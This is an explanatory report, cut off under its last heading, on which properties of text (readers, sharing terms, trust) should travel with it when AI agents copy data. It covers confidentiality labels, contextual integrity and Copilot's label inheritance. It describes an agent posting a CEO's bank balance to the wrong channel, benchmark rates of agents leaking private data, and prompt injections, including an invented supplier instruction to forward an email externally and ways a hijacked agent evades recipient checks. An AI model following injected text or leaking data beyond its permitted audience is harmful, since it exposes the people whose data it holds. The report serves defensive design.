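# Which properties of content should travel with it when AI agents move data between contexts

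## How agents move text and what a copy leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a mailbox, a chat service or a database, to finish a task. Much of that work is moving text. An agent reads an email and posts a summary for a team, fills in a record from a PDF, or hands a document to another agent. Each place that text leaves or enters is a context, with its own audience and expectations about what happens to things written there.

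Text in a context has properties besides its words, including who may read it, why its author shared it and on what conditions, if any, how far its source can be trusted, and whether any apparent instructions in it come from someone entitled to give them. A person forwarding an email usually keeps some of these in mind, but an agent copying text into a new context often carries over little besides the words. Computer security researchers took up a version of this problem for files and programs in the 1970s, asking what should follow a piece of information when it moves, in what form, and who may alter it on the way.

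### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The program that runs the model first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools and the user's message. It turns the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model produces more tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

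Each result goes on the end of the prompt, so the prompt keeps growing. An email the agent opened at its third step is normally still there at its thirtieth, when the agent may be writing to someone else about a different subject. The text the model receives at one step is the context window, and its size is limited. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which is another copy.

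When Codex reads a file in Bolin's example, the item it adds to the prompt has a type, an identifier that links it to the tool call, and the output as text. The item has no field for who may read the file or who wrote it.

Messages in the prompt have roles (system, developer, user and assistant, in falling order of priority), which give the model some indication of whose words are whose, but the roles are themselves just more input to the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, points out that language models combine trusted and untrusted text into "a single stream of tokens". Databases once had a similar weakness, and engineers dealt with it by separating commands from user data, so that the database never runs user data as a command. A context window has no such separation. Developers can put markers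 around the untrusted parts, but according to the paper, persistent attackers have kept getting past them.

### The sales email

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article on building secure agents, gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. The inbox holds a preview of the quarterly sales from Priya and a message from Marco, who is curious about the numbers but isn't allowed to see them yet. Unless something prevents it, the agent might answer Marco with Priya's figures. The example below is an invented extension of this case, with a more awkward email.

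Priya emails Alex that sales came to $4.2 million, with an earlier figure of $4.6 million struck out just before it. She asks Alex not to share the figure before Friday. The email loads a small image from a web address. Further down, Priya has pasted a paragraph from a supplier that contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the whole message to an outside address. Alex's agent has to use the email to answer a question in a team chat that Marco also reads, enter the sales figure in a database, and put the email's text in the prompt of a second agent that drafts the quarterly report.

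The email's words contain the sales figure and the request about Friday, but the request is an ordinary sentence, not a date that a program could compare with the calendar. The markup contains the image address and the strike-through, which is a pair of tags around the old number. Without the tags, the email reads "$4.6 million $4.2 million", and nothing shows that Priya withdrew the first figure. The mail system holds the sender's address, the list of recipients and the permissions on Alex's mailbox. The only evidence of who wrote the supplier's paragraph may be a line Priya wrote above it.

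Some of the rules that govern the email are unwritten. Priya and Alex both assume that Alex may use the number to plan next week's work, and that mentioning it to the finance colleague who calculated it wouldn't break a promise. Contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the context it came from, covers expectations like these.

Here is what happens to each property if the agent copies plain text and takes no special care:

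| Property of the email | Team chat | Database | Second agent's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read it | Lost; everyone in the chat can read the answer, Marco included | Lost; anyone with access to the table can read the figure | Lost; the second agent has no list of permitted readers |
| "Not before Friday" | Lost unless the agent repeats it | Lost | Survives as a sentence |
| Who wrote it | Lost unless the agent credits Priya; the answer comes from Alex's agent | Lost unless the table has a column for it | Priya's name may survive; the edge of the supplier's paragraph may not |
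| Struck-out figure | Lost; the agent may quote either number | Lost; one number goes in, perhaps the wrong one | Both numbers survive, the strike-through does not |
| Image address | Lost in a plain-text answer | Lost | Lost with the markup |
| Supplier's instruction | Lost if the agent writes only the figure | Lost; a number field cannot hold it | Survives in full |

A few of these losses are helpful. A column of numbers can't easily carry an attack, so the supplier's sentence doesn't reach the table. But the 4.2 million in the table also looks as final, and as free to use, as the figures above it.

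Of the three destinations, the second agent's prompt keeps the most text and is probably the most dangerous, because the supplier's sentence arrives whole but may arrive without the line that identified its author. Copying can also give text more authority. If the first agent pastes the email into the message that sets the second agent's task, the supplier's sentence then has the user role, which normally belongs to the person the agent works for.

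### A bank balance in the wrong channel

A small mistake by an agent can expose private data. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, retells a case from a Business Insider report that the press covered in October 2026. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up a personal "CFO" agent to review his private bank accounts and write him a monthly report. The agent had read-only access, and Mac told it to report only to him, through a group chat for his agents named "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report in a channel called "Exec-team" in his company's Slack workspace. The post showed Mac's personal balance, his savings and his biggest expenses of the month. His head of product wrote to him, thinking he had meant to post the company's balance.

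The leak happened without an attacker. Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his Grok Bot agents, and all of them shared the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) also links the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer. xAI, which makes Grok Bot, designed the Bots to share their own computer in the cloud and advertises this. After the leak, Mac disconnected everything, from his calendars to his bank.

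The read-only permission limited what the agent could do at the bank, and nothing in this account suggests that it failed. It did not control where the numbers went afterwards. The restriction that mattered, "report only to me", was a sentence in the agent's instructions, and two channels had similar names.

Permissions on files have the same gap, which Sandhu's 1993 tutorial, *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, illustrates with three users. Tom wants Dick, but not Harry, to read a private file, so he gives Dick permission to read it. Dick copies the contents into a new file, which belongs to Dick, and lets Harry read that. No one has broken the rule on Tom's file. Even if Dick is loyal, a text editor that Harry has tampered with could make the copy while Dick works. An agent is in the same position as the editor and, as Mac found, can make such a copy without being tampered with.

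### Labels, and the terms that go with them

As a remedy, Sandhu describes attaching the rule to the information as well as to the place where it is stored. A label is data attached to content that records one of the content's properties in a form software can check. A confidentiality label records who may read the content, and an integrity label records whether the content came from an untrusted source or was influenced by one.

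A source is a point where data enters the agent's work, such as Alex's inbox or Mac's bank connection. A sink is a point where data leaves or takes effect, such as the team chat, the database, or the second agent's prompt. Displaying a web image is a sink that is easy to miss, because it sends a request to somebody's server and that request can carry data out. Microsoft therefore suggests treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels.

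Taint is a mark that spreads from an input to everything derived from it. If the supplier's paragraph is untrusted, so is any summary the agent writes after reading it, even one that repeats none of the supplier's words. When a result draws on several inputs, the join of their labels is the least restrictive label that meets all their restrictions. In Microsoft's version of the example, only Alex may see a reply that the agent writes after reading both Priya's email and Marco's.

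The supplier's sentence is a prompt injection, text placed in data that an agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Real prompt injections look similar. Heaton relays an example from the security companies Barracuda and Malwarebytes, in which a phishing email contained hidden text that a summarising assistant could read. The text was an instruction to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's bank details.

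In information-flow control, software labels data at its source, carries the labels over to whatever the agent derives from that data, and checks them before each action at a sink. The checks run outside the model, so they don't depend on what the model understands. Microsoft argues that any action an agent can take at a user's request can also result from a model's mistake or an attacker's injection, and that one check can catch both.

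If Mac's balance had carried a label naming him as its only reader, a program could have compared that label with the members of Exec-team and held the post back. Microsoft's sample rule for chat messages makes this kind of comparison only when the agent has been exposed to untrusted data. The rule exists to stop injected text from widening an audience. If everything the agent has taken in counts as trusted, the message is sent regardless of who is in the channel. The bank connection might well have counted as trusted, and in that case Mac's report would still have gone out.

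Labels of this kind came largely out of American defence computing. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) gave a mathematical model of secrecy. In Sandhu's restatement, each file and each running program has a level, such as secret or unclassified. A program may read only files at or below its own level and write only to files at or above it, so the contents of a secret file cannot end up in an unclassified copy. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) generalised the idea. Her model has a set of security classes, a relation A → B meaning that information in class A may flow into class B, and a join A ⊕ B, the class of information that combines the two. Both A and B may flow into A ⊕ B, and any class that may receive each of them separately may receive the combination. (Those conditions, with a finite set of classes and a lowest one for public information,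 give the mathematical structure called a lattice.) For example, a note that mixes medical and financial records may go only where both kinds may go. Denning counted copying and message sending as flows, and allowed for containers whose class changes with their contents, a description that fits a context window fairly well. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) applied similar controls to trust, but in the opposite direction, so that unreliable information cannot flow into reliable files.

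### Three questions for every property

Classification levels such as "secret" suited armies and ministries, but Priya's email has a more mixed set of properties. How an agent should handle each property when it copies the email depends on three things.

Some properties restrict what an agent may do, and others grant it permission. The list of readers and the Friday condition restrict Alex's agent. Authority, the standing that an instruction has because of who issued it, grants permission, so the agent may post in the team chat because Alex told it to. The difference matters most when text arrives without its properties. The cautious assumption is then that a restriction existed and was lost, but that permission was never granted. An agent that wrongly assumes there was no restriction tells Marco the sales figure on Wednesday, and one that wrongly assumes it has permission follows a supplier's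 instructions. Trust can restrict or grant, since "untrusted" rules out actions and "trusted" allows them.

Software can check some properties but not others. A program can compare a list of readers with the members of a chat. It can enforce "not before Friday" once somebody has turned the sentence into a date and defined what counts as sharing. It has very little to go on when checking the understanding about the finance colleague. A property that software cannot check may still be worth carrying in words for a model or a person to read, but following it then depends entirely on that reader's judgement. Mac's "report only to me" was a rule of this kind.

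In the early models, labels stay as they are unless a security officer changes them, a rule Sandhu calls tranquility. Systems can relax this rule, but they need care because even making a label stricter can leak information. If a program that handles secrets reclassifies an unclassified file as secret, unclassified users can no longer see the file, and a malicious program can use such disappearances as a code to pass secrets to them. Alex's office has no security officer. Priya set the Friday condition, Alex gives the agent its orders, the company runs the mail system and its permissions, and the supplier wrote a paragraph of the text, so any of the four might claim a say over part of what the agent is about to copy.

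## Who may read the text: confidentiality labels

The audience is the easiest property of Priya's email to turn into a label, because mail systems and file stores already record who has access. The two main forms of confidentiality label are a level on a ranked scale, such as public, confidential or highly confidential, and a list of the people who may read the item. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses both in the theory behind FIDES, a Microsoft research system that applies information-flow control to agents. When an agent combines text from several places, the two forms can lead to different decisions about who may read the result.

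### Ranks and reader lists

When confidentiality labels are ranked, a combination takes the highest rank among its parts, so a summary of a public press release and a confidential forecast is confidential. The shortest useful scale has two ranks, as in an option GitHub offers agents. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, and the option labels text from public repositories "public" and text from private ones "private". Microsoft describes an attack that a rule using these labels can stop. A stranger posts a request in a public repository for a comment there containing information from a private one. An agent with access to both might comply. Once the agent has read the private material, however, its output counts as private, and the rule blocks that output from the public page.

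When labels list permitted readers, the label on a combined text is the intersection of its sources' lists. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text made from both. As the agent reads more, the list can shrink but not grow, so the label never becomes less restrictive.

For Alex's inbox, Microsoft's calculation starts from the people on each email. Priya's has the readers {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. A reply that draws on both has the label

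{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and the agent must not send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

and the agent could answer him without asking. Nobody has to tell the software that sales figures are sensitive, since the addresses on the two emails settle the matter. Without the copy to Marco, Priya can't have the reply either, although her figures are in it, because she never received Marco's message. Alex never drops out, as long as the agent reads only what Alex is allowed to read.

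A ranked scale fails when two documents have the same rank but different audiences. If a company marks both a salary review for the personnel department and a draft settlement for the lawyers as confidential, a memo built from both is also confidential, and that rank doesn't stop either department from reading the other's half. Intersecting the two reader lists would limit the memo to people on both, perhaps just the chief executive. Ranks work when everyone who may read highly confidential papers may also read confidential ones. GitHub's labels have the same weakness. Two private repositories can have different members, but text from either is labeled "private", and in Microsoft's description an agent that works only on private repositories can finish its task without interruption. Denning's lattice can represent this case because it allows classes where neither ranks above the other, such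 as medical and financial.

Neither form works when combined data is more sensitive than any of its parts. *Copilot for Microsoft 365* (copilotatwork) describes a case in which no source ranks above C3 on a company's scale, but the combined data belongs in C4. Reader lists don't help, because anyone who may read all the parts may read the whole. The suggested remedy is automatic labelling, in which software labels the finished document based on its contents.

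Ranks remain popular partly because people have to choose labels by hand and can manage only a few. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* warns that labelling becomes noticeably less effective when users have more than five main labels, or more than five sublabels under any one of them. A program can take a reader list from an email's address lines, but the list goes out of date. A colleague who joins the project in June won't be on the list from a May email, and one who left in April may still be on the list for an older file. A list of names also can't include a condition such as Priya's Friday.

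### The check before sending

A confidentiality label specifies who may read a text. An agent may send the text only if everyone who would receive it is permitted to read it. That includes every recipient of an email and everyone in a group chat, so the agent must not send the text if even one of them lacks permission.

Under Microsoft's sample rule for Teams, its chat service, a program fetches the list of channel members and crosses off everyone who may read the content. If nobody is left, it sends the message. Otherwise it first asks the user, naming the people who would learn something new. For Alex's post in the team chat, it would name Marco. The sample also makes an exception for agents that have read only trusted data, which the rule given by Costa and colleagues lacks. The program checks the membership only at the moment of sending, so it can't protect the text from someone who joins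 the channel later and scrolls back.

Some products check less than this. Microsoft's Channel Agent answers questions in a Teams channel. Microsoft acknowledges that the agent checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of everyone else in the channel. If Alex asked about a file that Marco can't open, Marco could still read the agent's summary in the channel. Microsoft warns the person asking about this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off.

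The recipient check also limits what a hijacked agent can leak. Suppose the model follows the instruction in the supplier's paragraph and requests a tool call that forwards Priya's email to an outside address. The program blocks the call because the address isn't among the permitted readers. But the model could still follow the supplier's instruction by sending Priya a false figure, or by sending Marco anything he is already allowed to read. The check would pass both messages because their recipients are permitted readers. Costa and colleagues note that the rule limits the effect of an attack but doesn't prevent it. To stop the false message as well, they add a trust rule that permits a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it.

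Costa and colleagues' system guarantees only that secret text never flows directly into a public place. An observer may still learn something from which tools an agent calls. For example, if an injected instruction made the agent refresh a public web page only when sales had passed $4 million, anyone watching the page would learn whether they had, without seeing the figure itself. The guarantee doesn't cover clues such as timing either. Preventing such leaks would more or less mean forbidding an agent to interact with anything public after it had read anything secret, which they judge too restrictive to be useful.

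### How Microsoft 365 Copilot passes labels on

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, applies a simpler rule in everyday use. It uses "sensitivity labels" from Purview, Microsoft's data protection tools. An organisation's administrators list the labels, such as General or Confidential, and the order of the list sets each label's priority. The software stores the label in the metadata of a file or email, as plain text that other programs can read. An item can have only one sensitivity label from its own organisation.

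When someone asks Copilot to write a document from existing files, the process runs roughly like this:

1. Copilot uses only material that the user may open. If a source has encryption, the user needs the right to view it and also the right to copy text out of it, which Microsoft calls EXTRACT. With the viewing right alone, the user gets a link and no summary.
2. The new content inherits the highest-priority label among its sources, along with that label's protection settings. In an example from Microsoft, a proposal based on a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief about competitors becomes Highly Confidential.
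3. If the destination already has a label, the inherited one replaces it when the existing label has lower priority, even if a person chose that label by hand. Purview's other automatic labelling leaves manual choices alone. A higher-priority label stays.
4. If Copilot can't apply the inherited label, it doesn't insert the text. This happens when the destination is read-only, when the destination has encryption and the user has no right to change its label, or when administrators haven't made the inherited label available to that user.

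The user can still replace the inherited label afterwards, as Microsoft notes.

Inheritance doesn't work for an encrypted source if the author chose the permissions person by person, or if somebody encrypted the item separately from its label. In both cases, the user can't send the text to the new document. Copilot can't read anything under Double Key Encryption, a scheme in which the customer holds one of two keys, and it doesn't return emails encrypted with the S/MIME standard. Copilot can read a password-protected document while the user has it open in the same app, but the new document doesn't inherit the password.

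The choice in step 2 has the weakness of any ranked scale. A Purview label has a rank and can also apply encryption that names particular readers, but Copilot chooses between labels by rank and doesn't intersect their reader lists. Suppose the finance department's label outranks the legal department's. A document made from both departments' files then gets the finance label, and finance staff can read passages that came from the lawyers. The result is safe only if the administrators ordered the labels so that each one's readers may also read everything below it. Microsoft advises putting the most restrictive label at the top of the priority order, but Copilot follows whatever order the administrators set.

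Microsoft has extended inheritance gradually, from drafts in Word in early 2024 to files that Copilot itself generates, which were added in a release on July 1, 2026 (Kusenberg, *Copilot Created the Document*, 2026). Before that release, users had to remember to protect such files themselves, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026). The newer feature seems less safe when labeling fails. If Copilot can't label a generated file, it notifies the user, who should sort out the label before sharing or storing the file, whereas step 4 would have kept the text out of the document.

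Microsoft states that the same rule now applies to Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out long tasks across several apps, when it creates Word, PowerPoint or Outlook content. Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026) reports that a spoken summary takes the strictest source label when the user saves it to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, but currently has no label while it remains in the notebook where Copilot made it.

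### What stands behind a label

A document marked Highly Confidential may have strong encryption or no protection at all, because administrators can create labels that only display a classification. The label on a Copilot chat answer is also only informative. It is the highest-priority label among the data Copilot used, and Microsoft says it is there to educate the user. Kusenberg distinguishes this displayed label from the one in a generated file's metadata, which other software can read and act on. In Kusenberg's test, Copilot also wrote that the new report had kept its classification. Kusenberg did not count that sentence as evidence, since a model can write it whether or not the file has a label, and opened the file in Word to check.

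*Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) compares four controls that an organisation can attach to a label. Data loss prevention (DLP) is a set of rules that match content and restrict what people or programs do with it. Readers cannot tell from a label's name which of the four controls it applies.

| Behind the label | Effect on Copilot | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
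| Nothing | New content inherits the label | They see the name, and perhaps a header or footer |
| Encryption without the EXTRACT right | Cannot summarise the text | Cannot copy text from it |
| Double Key Encryption | Cannot read the text | The organisation must run its own key service |
| DLP rule for Copilot | Does not use the text, but may cite the item | None outside Copilot |
| Setting that blocks content analysis | Stops in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook; continues in Teams and Copilot Chat | Lose text prediction and label suggestions |

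Encryption stays with the file wherever it goes, but a DLP rule works only where Microsoft's software checks for the label. Microsoft says the rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and that DLP can't scan a file that a user uploads directly into a prompt.

Until recently the rule also missed files on a user's own computer, even when their labels were intact. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* explains that the software looked up each label by the file's address in Microsoft's online storage, which a local file doesn't have. Microsoft changed the design so that the app that has the file open supplies the label. A roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) marks the change as launched by July.

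### Sources with no label, or the wrong one

If none of the sources has a label, the new document inherits none. Copilot still checks that the user may open the sources, but otherwise treats them as unrestricted. For agents that get their data through tools, Microsoft's researchers suggest the safer default of treating the result of any tool that requires a sign-in as private.

Such gaps are common even in organisations that label carefully. Administrators can label a whole team or site, but the messages and files inside don't inherit that label, so Copilot's summary of a chat from a Confidential team shows no label. Copilot also doesn't recognise labels from other organisations or the separate labels that protect Teams meetings and chats. A meeting invitation's label covers the body but not the date or the list of attendees.

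Organisations can reduce the number of unlabelled files by setting a default label or requiring users to pick one, although Microsoft warns that both can produce inaccurate labels if users have no training. *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest* (Redmond, 2026) describes a November policy that applies a document library's default label to unlabelled files that predate the default. Each organisation can have one such policy, which can process ten sites. *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (Windows Forum, 2026) reports that Microsoft also plans to exclude unlabelled files and emails from Cowork's answers if its software has already classified them as sensitive. The estimated date is January 2027.

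Mistakes in labels pass from source to copy. If someone wrongly marks the sales preview General, Copilot's report on it inherits that label, and a later reader may assume someone chose it deliberately. Overly strict labels spread too. In Kusenberg's test, the company acquisition, finances and legal findings were all invented, but the report was still labelled Highly Confidential. The software had applied the rule correctly, because inheritance depends on where the text came from and doesn't reassess what it contains.

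### The confidential emails of early 2026

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential, in organisations whose DLP rules should have prevented it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes an advisory of February 3 in which Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders appeared to be unaffected.

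The problem dated from at least January 21. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft found the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault on February 3, but was still monitoring the rollout to the remaining customers on February 19. Microsoft later told the site that it had deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide. When Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the repaired system with a confidential message about a made-up "Project Bunny", Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

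Microsoft's defence was that the emails were the user's own and that nobody gained access to anything they weren't already authorised to see. That is fair by the recipient check, since the summary's only reader was already a permitted reader. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the two folders presumably held whole threads, including other people's messages. But the customers' rule restricted what Copilot could process, whoever was asking, and the software didn't enforce it for several weeks. Confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros remarked that checking that folder looks like an easy test to run before a release.

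## The purpose and conditions under which text was shared

Priya shared the sales figure for a reason and on a condition, and the reader list for her email records neither. The list would keep the figure out of the team chat on Wednesday, but also on the following Monday, when Priya no longer minds. It would also let the agent use the figure for any purpose, as long as only Alex saw the result.

### The five parameters of a flow

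The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity, a theory that deals with the terms under which information is shared. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she held that gathering and passing on information must suit the context and obey its norms of distribution, and she used the idea to argue that public surveillance can violate privacy. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she wrote that people care most that information "flows appropriately", and denied that the right to privacy is a right to control personal information or to have access to it restricted.

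A norm in this theory describes a flow by five parameters (Nissenbaum, 2013): the type of information, the data subject, the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle, which is the condition on which the information moves. Nissenbaum's examples of transmission principles include consent, confidence, sale and a warrant, and she called the range "an indefinitely large domain". This is awkward for software, because no fixed list will cover every condition people attach to what they share.

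Changing a single parameter of a flow, such as the recipient or the purpose, can make it improper to share the same sentence. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test case around an invented job applicant, Julian Mercer, who disclosed a 2017 misdemeanour during pre-employment screening. A recruiter may send the note about it to the compliance staff who review such disclosures, but not to the engineering manager who wants to know how the candidates are doing, although he works for the same company. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Claws in Plain Sight* where the purpose differs: a customer's postal address belongs in a delivery order but not in a product-support request.

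Nissenbaum's theory concerns information about people, whereas Priya's figure is about a company. Researchers extend the theory to such information without much trouble. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the five parameters to contracts, budgets and source code as well as to personnel files.

### What the sender can record, and what only the arrival reveals

For an agent that copies text, the useful way to sort the parameters is by when a program can know them.

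| Parameter | In Priya's email | When a program can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The company | When the text leaves |
| Information type | Unreleased quarterly sales | When the text leaves |
| Sender | Priya, then Alex's agent for any copy | Priya when the text leaves; each later sender at the time of copying |
| Recipient | Alex, then whoever is in the chat | Permitted recipients when the text leaves; actual ones on arrival |
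| Transmission principle | For Alex's planning, and not before Friday | The terms when the text leaves; whether the flow meets them on arrival |

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division for a clinic's document store. Each document's label supplies the subject, the information type and the transmission principle. The requester's credentials identify the recipient, and the sender is always the store. The label lists permitted roles, such as "Doctor", not individual physicians. A separate table records which patients each staff member is responsible for.

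The transmission principle matters both when someone shares the text and when an agent is about to pass it on. Priya can write "not before Friday" on Tuesday, but a program has to check the date when the agent is about to post. Consent and warrants also need checking then, since someone may give or withdraw them after the text has left its original context.

Conditions on sequences of events have a notation of their own, linear temporal logic. In 2006 Barth and three co-authors, Nissenbaum among them, used it to express norms drawn from legislation. An invented norm for Priya's email, in a simplified notation of that kind, might look like this:

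□ ( send(p, r, m) ∧ contains(m, figure) ∧ ¬told(r) → ◇⁻ Friday )

The box means "at every moment", and the diamond with a minus sign means "now or at some earlier moment". The formula requires that Friday has arrived whenever anyone (p) sends a recipient (r) a message (m) containing the figure, unless Priya has already told that recipient the figure. Replacing "Friday" with "Priya agreed" turns the date into a consent requirement. A program can evaluate either version if it has a way to decide what counts as containing the figure. The logic can't generate the norm, which, as Thornton and colleagues point out, is an input to the 2006 framework that somebody has to supply.

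### Can a label hold enough of the norm?

Thornton and colleagues want an accountable authority (a person, a group or a regulation) to decide in advance who should receive a document, and software to apply that decision mechanically. They argue that the decision can't be worked out from the document alone. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, limits who may see clinical records but doesn't specify which nurse in a clinic may open which patient's file.

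Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrivacyFlow* that no rule written in advance can cover every combination of context and scenario, so the agent has to reason about each case. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Say Something Else*, that fixed filtering rules are not enough on their own, since a detail that is fine to tell a close friend may be risky to tell a manager.

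"Not before Friday" partly supports each side. Suppose that on Thursday afternoon Alex asks the agent to update the team chat. With a date in the label, a program blocks any message that contains the figure, however Alex words the request. But the date doesn't settle whether the agent may tell a colleague that sales came in "comfortably above four million", or check the number with the finance colleague who calculated it. It also doesn't settle whether the agent may order extra stock that afternoon because sales were so good. The order doesn't contain the figure, but the supplier may guess from it that the quarter went well.

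Leaks by inference have occurred in tests. In a pilot run by Staab and colleagues, a meeting agenda revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review because it mentioned "remediation actions" and deviations from a procedure.

Judging each flow afresh has its own weakness, because it depends on context that may not have travelled with the data. A second agent that finds only the 4.2 million in the database has no reason to suspect a condition. Staab and colleagues' own system also needs this context. For every piece of data in a plan, the model records who created it, where it came from and why someone collected it, and only then considers whether to share it. These notes serve as labels. The benchmark used to grade the system also relies on fixed answers. Each sensitive fact has an "allow-set" of people who may know it, which Staab and colleagues liken to the labels in FIDES, the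 Microsoft research system. The agent can't see the allow-sets and must infer them from the social setting.

So the two camps disagree about less than it first seems. Both need the terms of sharing in recorded form, and what divides them is who should write the terms down and who should have the last word. For Priya's email, the sensible arrangement is probably to use both. A date that code enforces gives a minimum, and her original sentence travels alongside for the cases that the date can't settle. The model's judgement could then add restrictions, such as holding back the stock order, but it couldn't lift the one Priya set. (Lifting a condition is a separate decision, and it matters who makes it.)

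### Two laws that attach conditions to data

Under US federal rules (42 CFR 2.32), a treatment programme that discloses substance-use treatment records with a patient's written consent must include a written notice with each disclosure. The notice warns the recipient that federal rules restrict further use and disclosure. Since a 2024 revision, each disclosure must also include a copy of the consent or a clear explanation of its scope. A clinic's agent that pasted only the diagnosis into an email would break the rule, even if the patient had agreed to the disclosure and the email went to the right recipient.

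Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. This principle, called purpose limitation, restricts reuse but does not require a note on every copy. When an organisation wants to reuse data for a new purpose without consent or a specific law to rely on, Article 6 requires it to consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for people, and any safeguards.

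The American notice is fixed in advance and stays with the record, while the European test requires a new judgement when the data is reused. But an agent can't compare the new purpose with the original unless the original has been preserved, so in practice the European rule also gives organisations a reason to keep the purpose with the data.

### How well agents judge unaided

Four sets of tests from 2026 measure whether agents share appropriately when nothing outside the model stops them.

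Fu and colleagues wrote 125 office tasks in which information moves in one of five directions: up to a superior, down to staff, sideways to a peer, diagonally across the organisation, or out to an external party. In the standard setting, the agent finds four items that the recipient needs and four that they shouldn't have. PrivacyBench, by Staab and colleagues, and AgentCIScope, by Guo and colleagues, both appeared in October. In PrivacyBench, one user gives an agent four to eight tasks in a row while new emails, notes and calendar entries keep arriving. AgentCIScope's tasks run across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In August, Dong and colleagues examined the arguments an agent fills in when it calls a tool, which users rarely see. They gave a model a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, asked it to prepare a neutral product offer, and in most sessions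 added a memo claiming that the offer required those details.

| Test | Size | Tested | Leaks without an added defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 125 tasks | 9 models | In 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks |
| Staab and colleagues | 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences | 6 models | In 10.5% to 31.9% of tasks, and 47.1% to 87.0% of sequences |
| Guo and colleagues | 936 tasks | 12 agents built on 8 models | In 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks |
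| Dong and colleagues | 120 sessions | 5 models | In 60 of 120 sessions |

The rates are not comparable with one another, and none estimates how often agents leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, so their figures come from a stress test. Dong and colleagues used a single task and captured the tool calls before anything left the machine. The other three studies used language models to detect leaks, though people who checked samples for Fu's and Guo's teams mostly agreed with the models' verdicts. The models Fu's team tested, which include GPT-5 and Grok-3, are now old. Guo's team tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% or 45.0% of tasks, depending on the software around it. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, the lowest rate of all, and in 43.6% in a different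 framework.

Failure at the task doesn't explain the leaks. In PrivacyBench, 85.6% to 92.3% of leaks happened in tasks where the agent did what the user wanted. Every agent in AgentCIScope completed at least 93% of its tasks. DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least in Fu's tests, but it also passed on only 53% of the information the recipients needed.

The models are best at protecting information that looks secret in any context. Averaged over Guo's 12 agents, leak rates were 17.1% for credit card details and 29.4% for US social security numbers, but 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. This is close to the reverse of contextual integrity, under which agents should attend to the flow more than to the type of data. Agents do take some account of the recipient. Fu and colleagues found fewer leaks to staff than to superiors, and generally fewer to outsiders than within the company.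 But the agents were much worse at judging which information was appropriate for which role, and might, for instance, reveal the price at which their own side would walk away from a negotiation.

Innocent-sounding requests made agents leak more. In the case of Julian Mercer, the recruiting coordinator asked for a "complete and precise" update that kept to the source wording. GPT-6 Astra included the misdemeanour in its email to the engineering manager, though nobody had asked for it. When Fu and colleagues had users tell GPT-5 to be thorough, leaks increased, and when users also listed where to look, the share of tasks with a leak nearly doubled. The agent also passed on less of the necessary information.

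Running each AgentCIScope task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points. An agent that handles Priya's email correctly once may still get it wrong the next time with the same instructions.

### Telling the model the rule

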